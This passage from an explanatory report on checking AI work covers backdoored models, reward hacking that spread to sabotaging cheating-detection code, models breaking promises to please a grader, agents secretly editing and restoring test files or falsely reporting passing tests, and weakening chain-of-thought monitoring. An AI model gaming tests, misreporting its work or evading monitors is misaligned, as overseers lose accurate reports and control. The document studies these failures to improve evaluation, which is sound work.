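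The second construction hides the backdoor even from a customer who has the complete network and its training data. The company follows the agreed training method and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. To distinguish the result from a network trained without tampering, the customer would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of network, one of them with a single hidden layer. They left open whether it can be done with other training methods, so their proof doesn't establish that the same trick would work on a large language model.

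The result is a serious obstacle to certifying a finished model by inspection. Even if a training method always produced classifiers that small changes to an input could not fool, a company could plant an undetectable backdoor in it. The resulting classifier would look the same, but a small change to any input could fool it. A customer such as the bank can instead check how the company made the model. If the bank supplies the random numbers and the company proves that it ran the agreed training on them, the company cannot plant this backdoor. However, the proof would take considerably more work than the training, and this check is much harder to apply when the customer is paying for the company's expertise and has no agreed method to check.

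Backdoors planted through training data can't be hidden so well. Many attacks on language models add training examples that pair a trigger with a bad response. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the secret rule for what counts as a trigger affects training only through labels marking which inputs should get that response. It proves that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by rerunning the training, because the training that plants the rule also learns it from the examples. For the same reason, a rule that is too hard to learn can't be planted this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and may have none until someone has used the backdoor.

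### How training against verifiers can shape motives

Developers also use verifiers to decide which attempts to reward in reinforcement learning, so verifiers affect what a model learns. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat on tests. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals, though nobody had rewarded either behavior. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

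Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the model kept cheating. How the model interpreted its cheating therefore seems to have mattered more than the cheating itself. The researchers chose tasks with known weaknesses and told the model about the exploits, so the study shows that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour in realistic training, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

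When a grader rewards what the developers want, researchers can't tell from outputs alone whether a model is seeking reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore made models believe that the two differed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty, while the other's described the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the models had nothing to imitate. The researchers avoided the simpler method of stating the preferences in the prompt because capable models can recognise that as a test.

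The team compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that included no safety training. Each version had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, in a task that it could finish only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
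|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version sided with the grader in both cases. An evaluator who saw only the copy that kept its promise 91% of the time might have concluded that the model was honest, even though its honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, had similar results.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, o3's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. They then tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b whose training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had taught it to cheat by editing test files. On short Python tasks,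 reversing the documents changed the original model's use of the grader's preferred style by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the figure rose only from 2 to 15.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, on mostly short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The method mostly identified the right authority in models that the team had trained to please a known one, but it had trouble with a model trained to please users, which appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The comparison between the early and late versions is more reliable than any single percentage, because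 both versions saw the same documents.

A little arithmetic shows how a motive can spread when nobody rewards it directly. Suppose training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward. A simple form of the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, then gives:

*change in the share of attempts with a trait = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward*

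Suppose that in 10% of attempts the model reasons about what the grader wants, and that these attempts pass 60% of the time while the rest pass 50% of the time. The covariance between this habit and the reward is 0.009 and the average reward is 0.51, so one round of training raises the habit's share of attempts from 10% to about 11.8%. If the pass rates stayed the same, the share would reach 81% after twenty rounds. If both kinds of attempt passed equally often, the covariance would be zero and the verifier would not remove the habit.

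*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this equation on a small simulated model whose reward depends only on the quality of an action. A trait that tended to accompany high quality became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer. The equation closely matched both changes. A trait that no attempt displayed could not spread, however strongly it would have correlated with reward.

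*Physics of RL*, which uses a mathematical toy model of reinforcement learning, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. For example, if a developer spends 1,000 rounds of training on one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can be rewarded in every round. If the developer spreads the rounds evenly over 100 kinds of task, each such trick can be rewarded in only ten rounds, but the habit of working out what the grader will score highly can be rewarded in all 1,000. In the toy model, reward-seeking can dominate even if it is very rare at first, if the training is varied enough.

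These predictions come from simplified models and assume that reward-seeking earns at least some extra reward. Developers often add more varied tests so that narrow tricks stop working. If the predictions hold for real training, this could also strengthen the general habit of pleasing graders.

### A floor on dangerous capability

Verifiers can still answer one safety question, which is whether a model can do something dangerous. Suppose evaluators hide a long random password in a simulated company network and ask a model to find it. If the model returns the password, and could only have got it from the network, then the model and its tools can break into that network. This conclusion doesn't depend on the model's motives, because a model can't fake an ability when the check is this strict.

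Evaluators should usually measure dangerous abilities by whether at least one attempt succeeds, since attackers can try again. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts. A pass that evaluators would normally reject as cheating may also count, because a criminal has no reason to follow the rules of the test. It should count only if the shortcut would also exist outside the test, unlike a leaked answer file.

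A verified success shows that a model can do a task, but failures don't show that it can't, since poor tools, a small budget or sandbagging can hide an ability. One verified break-in is therefore enough reason for a developer to add safeguards, and even a hundred failed attempts don't justify leaving them out.

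## Combining verifiers with human and AI review

How much a second check adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose a test suite passes 20% of wrong patches and a human reviewer passes 25%. If their errors are independent, the reviewer passes a quarter of the wrong patches that got through the tests, so 5% of wrong patches get past both. If the reviewer misses every fault that the tests miss, 20% get past both, the same as with the tests alone.

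Errors can overlap even when the tests and the reviewer have nothing in common, because some faults are hard for anyone to find. Suppose half of the wrong patches are so obviously wrong that neither check passes them. For the overall rates to stay the same, the tests must pass 40% of the subtle half and the reviewer 50%. If their errors on the subtle patches are independent, 20% of those patches get past both, which is 10% of all wrong patches and twice the figure obtained by multiplying the two overall rates.

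To measure how often a reviewer misses the same faults as the tests, a team can take patches with known faults that the tests miss, mix them into the reviewer's ordinary work, and count how many the reviewer passes. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, so their review added information beyond the test results.

Extra checks also reject more correct work. If the tests reject 10% of correct patches and the reviewer independently rejects 20%, requiring both to accept will reject 28% of them. A team that can't accept this rate might send disagreements to another reviewer instead of treating every rejection as final.

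### Matching evidence to claims

Multiplying the error rates of two checks makes sense only when both check the same thing. Two kernels both check that a proof is valid, so an invalid proof has to get past both. A kernel and a person who reads the theorem's statement check different things, so a mistake by either can let a bad result through.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accepted proofs have a formal statement that doesn't mean what people intended, and that a reader catches 80 of them, leaving 20 bad results. If one in every 10,000 proofs the kernel accepts is invalid, that adds an average of 0.1 bad results. A second kernel can remove at most that 0.1, while a second reader who independently catches 80% of the remaining faults would remove 16 of the 20. An extra check usually helps most where the doubt is greatest.

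| Claim | Suitable evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The checker worked correctly | Current versions of two unrelated checkers | A fault that affects both |
| The specification matches the intent | People who know the subject read it and try examples | A requirement that nobody thought of |
| The checks cover the inputs that matter | A proof for all inputs, or random tests drawn from real use | Inputs the theorem excludes, or a change in use |
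| The model earned the pass | New tasks, held-out tests and a record the model can't edit | A remembered answer, which leaves no trace in the record |
| The ability carries over to other tasks | Repeated attempts at a random sample of those tasks | Tasks unlike the sample |
| People can maintain the code | Review by its maintainers | Maintainers who want different things |
| The model reports its work honestly | Its reports compared with the record, under varied conditions | Situations that nobody has tried |

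In the simplest combination, people read the specification and let the checker verify the proof. Buzzard's four questions about a Lean result are based on this approach.

### Tests written by models

Models can write extra tests much faster than people can, but those tests may accept wrong patches or reject right ones. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *SWEPATCHTEST*. They collected 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for 619 repair tasks, and ran each task's official tests to sort the patches into right and wrong. They then had 12 agents write their own tests for each task.

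A good set of tests must meet three criteria: it fails on the original faulty code and passes on the reference patch, accepts every correct patch in the collection, and rejects every incorrect one. The agent running GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but its tests met all three criteria on only 9.2% of tasks. The table compares this agent with two others.

| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | Tasks meeting all three criteria |
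|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

The top-ranked model is not the best choice for every purpose. Suppose 70 of 100 patches are right and a team keeps only those that pass the generated tests. At these rates, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would keep about 35 right patches and at most four wrong ones, while Claude Opus 4.8's would keep about 54 right patches and at most eight wrong ones. About nine in ten of the patches kept would be right with either model, but GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would reject about half of the right patches.

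In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when its default setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference patch, as they should. But the issue did not specify the order of the addresses or an error message for an empty setting, and on both points the model's tests differed from the official ones. They did not check the order, which the official tests do, so they accepted a patch that the official tests reject. They also required an error message when the setting was empty, so they rejected a patch that the official tests accept.

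A patch counts as "right" here if it passed the official tests, so a generated test that catches a fault they missed is scored as mistaken. This could matter on DeepSWE's tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted just 34% of the "right" patches. Yao and colleagues found faults in 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE attempts they examined. If the same share of these patches were faulty, and the generated tests had rejected all of those, they would still have failed to accept about 39% of the patches that were truly right. The official tests' weaknesses therefore probably explain only part of the low acceptance rate.

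Lu and colleagues also removed the tasks whose faults were easy to reproduce, so these figures are worse than a team should expect on ordinary bugs. But they may be too favourable for a model that checks its own patch. The patches came from many different agents, whereas a model that misreads an issue may repeat the mistake in its tests. A failed generated test is therefore a good reason for someone to look at a patch, but it is too unreliable to justify rejecting the patch automatically.

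### Lean checks for a written proof

Most mathematical proofs are still written in ordinary language. An AI model can grade them directly but may overlook a gap, while Lean can check only what someone has translated into its formal language. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines AI grading with Lean checking.

Their system divides a written proof into small steps and picks out the suspicious ones. It writes a Lean statement of what each suspicious step has to establish, and a language model scores whether the statement means the same as the original. If the score is high enough, an agent tries to prove or disprove the statement. Running out of time counts as inconclusive, since a true statement can be hard to prove. The system then names the first wrong step or judges the proof correct.

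GPT-5.4 checked proofs for 350 olympiad-style problems in algebra and number theory. To be right, it had to find the first wrong step or correctly report that there was none. It was right on 253 proofs (72%) alone and 285 (81%) with the system's help. On 200 university-level proofs, the system's help raised its score from 75% to 84.5%.

Adding Lean evidence helped only when the researchers controlled what Lean was checking. When they relaxed the required faithfulness score, the number of correct verdicts on the olympiad problems fell from 285 to 248, no better than GPT-5.4 alone. When they kept the proof's original, larger steps, the number fell to 213, clearly worse than GPT-5.4 alone.

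Large steps are a problem because Lean can confirm a conclusion without checking the faulty reasoning that led to it. Suppose a proof goes from x = 2 to x² = 5, and from there to x² > 3. The conclusion follows from x = 2, so a prover given only the start and the end will succeed, and the grader may count this in favor of a proof that contains a false line.

Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller and weaker grader, gave 188 correct verdicts alone and 259 with the full system. With the relaxed faithfulness requirement it gave 248, still well above its result alone. GPT-4o, an old model by current standards, wrote all the proofs, so these results don't show how well the system would find a newer model's subtler mistakes.

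### Auditing a benchmark with agents and engineers

OpenAI used both AI agents and engineers to audit SWE-bench Pro, and judged about 30% of the tasks broken. An automatic filter first examined each task's instructions, tests and attempts by models, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a real omission from a detail that a competent programmer could work out. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final judgement.

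Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed a view from the instructions, tests and reference patch before they saw the automatic analysis, a sensible precaution because a reviewer who reads someone else's verdict first may adopt it. OpenAI reports that the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' on the type of flaw in 74% of cases. This figure doesn't show how often the five engineers agreed with each other.

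The engineers gave a task several labels more often than the agents did, and they chose weak tests as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. An audit that relied on the agents alone would have found fewer of the tasks where wrong patches can pass.

However, both reviews covered only tasks flagged by the same filter, so neither could find a flaw in the 445 it had not flagged. If 10% of those are broken, the audit missed about 44 tasks. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged tasks would limit how many could plausibly be broken. If all 60 tasks in a sample were sound, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 5%, or 22 tasks.

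Including unflagged tasks would also have tested the engineers' judgment. No flagged task had "not broken" as its most common label, which may mean that the filter was very accurate or that the engineers expected to find something wrong with every task they received.

When two reviews are independent, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 faults in a program and another finds 50, with 20 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults, so the second's 50 are probably about half of all the faults. That makes about 100 in total, of which the two reviewers found 70 and missed about 30. Biologists use the same method to count fish, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If some faults are easier for everyone to find, the overlap will be larger and the estimate of missed faults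 too low.

### Comparing an agent's account with a record

To find out whether an agent earned a pass, reviewers can ask it what it did or read a record of its actions. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) compared the two methods on short programming problems from ImpossibleBench, which alters the tests so that no honest solution can pass. Software outside the agent's reach recorded every command it ran and every file it changed. Three Claude models produced 55 passes on the impossible problems, always by adding a special case to the code to satisfy the faulty test. Ghosh compared these with 202 honest passes on the original problems.

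| Method | Cheats caught (of 55) | Honest passes flagged (of 202) |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge reading the full record | 55 | 5 |
| AI judge reading only the agent's final report | 55 | 5 |
| Fixed rules applied to the record | 27 | 5 |

The rules did badly because they looked for signs such as a test's exact values in the program, so they missed special cases written in other ways. An AI judge could recognise these by reading the code.

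The judge could succeed with only the final report because the models were candid when asked for one. All 55 reports named the special case. When they weren't asked for a report, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 didn't mention it in any of 52 cheating runs. Evaluators should ask for a report, since doing so takes little effort. However, these models had no obvious reason to hide anything, and the request invited disclosure by asking for anything the user should know.

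The record is still useful because it shows actions that can't be seen in the finished work. In three runs, Sonnet changed the test file so that the impossible test would pass, ran the tests and then restored the file. Anyone who compared the test file before and after each run would have seen no change. In five of 40 runs in another experiment, the agent began by writing a report that said the tests passed, although it hadn't run them yet. The tests then failed, and the agent corrected all five reports before finishing.

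Ghosh concludes that a judge should read the record as evidence, and that the record should not replace the judge. This fits the results, but the perfect scores need some caution. The judge was Sonnet 5.5, so it might share blind spots with the agents it judged, and nearly all the cheating was by Sonnet and easy to recognise. Using a judge from another developer and having people check a sample would test whether the scores are reliable.

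Announcing a review also changes the behavior it measures. On 60 of the impossible problems, Sonnet cheated 22 times with the ordinary instructions and six times when those instructions also included the sentence "This session is recorded." Telling agents about the recording seems worthwhile, but the lower rate applies only to sessions with that notice.

People often test AI reviewers on examples found by hand. AISI did this with the AI monitor that looked for cheating in its hacking evaluations, and warns that its counts of cheating are lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Examples found by hand can't show how often the monitor misses a kind of cheating that people also overlook.

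### Where the added layers are weak

AI reviewers are least reliable on questions that no verifier can answer, where people would most like help. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Experienced researchers supplied the reference answers. Four of them independently scored each group of proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

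Even the experts' agreement was low at first, at an estimated 53%. It rose to 68% after the discussions, counting only judgements that the researchers were strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preference on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the strongest models on agentic tasks. Each score has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points, so the test can't rank the models reliably, but it gives no reason to trust any of them with this decision.

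The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the experts could discuss a proposal and change their minds. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubts that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. The 77% is the rate at which researchers agree with each other, which may differ from how often they correctly predict which research will succeed. Still, a model that can't predict what experts will conclude is a poor substitute for asking them. Self-review may not help much either, since *rTaste* (2026) found that research agents were worse at judging their own proposed experiments than at writing them.

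Another weakness concerns the reasoning that models write before they answer, which reviewers often read to see how a model reached its result. It can expose a shortcut that the finished work hides. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found in AISI's pre-release tests of new models that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

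One reason is that models need to write down less of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, without written working GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable, though it calls its two measures imperfect proxies.

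When a model admits to a shortcut in its visible reasoning, that will remain good evidence that it took one, but the lack of any mention is becoming weaker evidence that it didn't. Suppose an agent gets 20% of its passes through shortcuts, and honest runs never look suspicious. If its reasoning reveals the shortcut in 80% of those cases, a pass with clean reasoning has about a 5% chance of being unearned. If its reasoning reveals only 30%, the chance is about 15%. Reviewers should therefore rely more on the record of what the agent did and on tests it has not seen.

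### Assessing one coding agent

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to repair bugs in its billing software. The company picks 200 bugs at random from last year's reports and removes the later fixes from the agent's computer. The code is private, so the agent is unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The company gives the agent one attempt at each bug and records every command it runs. The agent's patches pass the tests on 163 of the 200 bugs, or about 82%.

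The company first checks whether the agent earned those passes. An AI reviewer from a different developer compares the agent's reports with the record and flags five reports. An engineer reads the five and confirms that three patches only return the answer a test expects. The company counts those three as failures, which leaves 160 passes.

Engineers then review 40 of the 160 patches, chosen at random. The company mixes in 20 patches with known faults that the tests miss. The engineers catch 15 of these 20, or 75%, and find faults in six of the agent's 40. At that detection rate, about eight of the 40, or one in five, are probably wrong, so about 128 of the 160 are right. The engineers also read the 37 patches that failed the tests and find eight that are correct but failed for reasons such as a test that required one particular function name. The estimated success rate is therefore 136 out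 of 200, or 68%.

That estimate is rough because engineers reviewed only 40 patches. They found faults in six, so they might find faults in anywhere from 7% to 29% of all the passing patches, which puts the agent's success rate between about 53% and 76%. The planted faults may also be easier to spot than the agent's own mistakes, which would make the true success rate lower. Reviewing more patches would narrow the range much more than running the same tests again.

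If the company merged every patch that passed the tests and the check for cheating, about 20% of the merged patches would be wrong. Having an engineer review each one first, with the same 75% detection rate and no false alarms, would reduce that to about 6%. An engineer who has to read hundreds of patches may become less careful, so the company should keep planting faults and measuring how many the engineer misses.

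The function that splits a bill into instalments needs stronger evidence because a mistake in it would affect every customer. The agent writes it in Lean and proves that it returns the requested number of instalments and that they add up to the bill. An engineer who reads the theorem notices that a function could satisfy it by charging everything in the first month and nothing afterwards. She adds the requirement that no two instalments differ by more than a penny. The agent proves the new theorem, and two independent checkers accept the proof. The company can now rely on the function's arithmetic for every bill, but it still tests the compiled program because the proof covers only the source code.

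The 68% applies to bugs like last year's and is little evidence of how well the agent would design a new feature. None of the tests attacked the software, so the company has no evidence yet that the patches are secure. Engineers compared the agent's final report with the record in 60 randomly chosen runs and found no false statements, but with a sample that size, up to 5% of runs could still contain them. The company had also told the agent that it was recording every session.

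On this evidence, the company could reasonably let the agent propose repairs for ordinary bugs, with an engineer approving each repair. It should keep the agent away from the code that authorises payments until it has run security tests on the agent's work there and had a specialist review it. When the developer releases a new model, the company should repeat the assessment on a fresh sample of bugs, because the 68% applies only to the old model.
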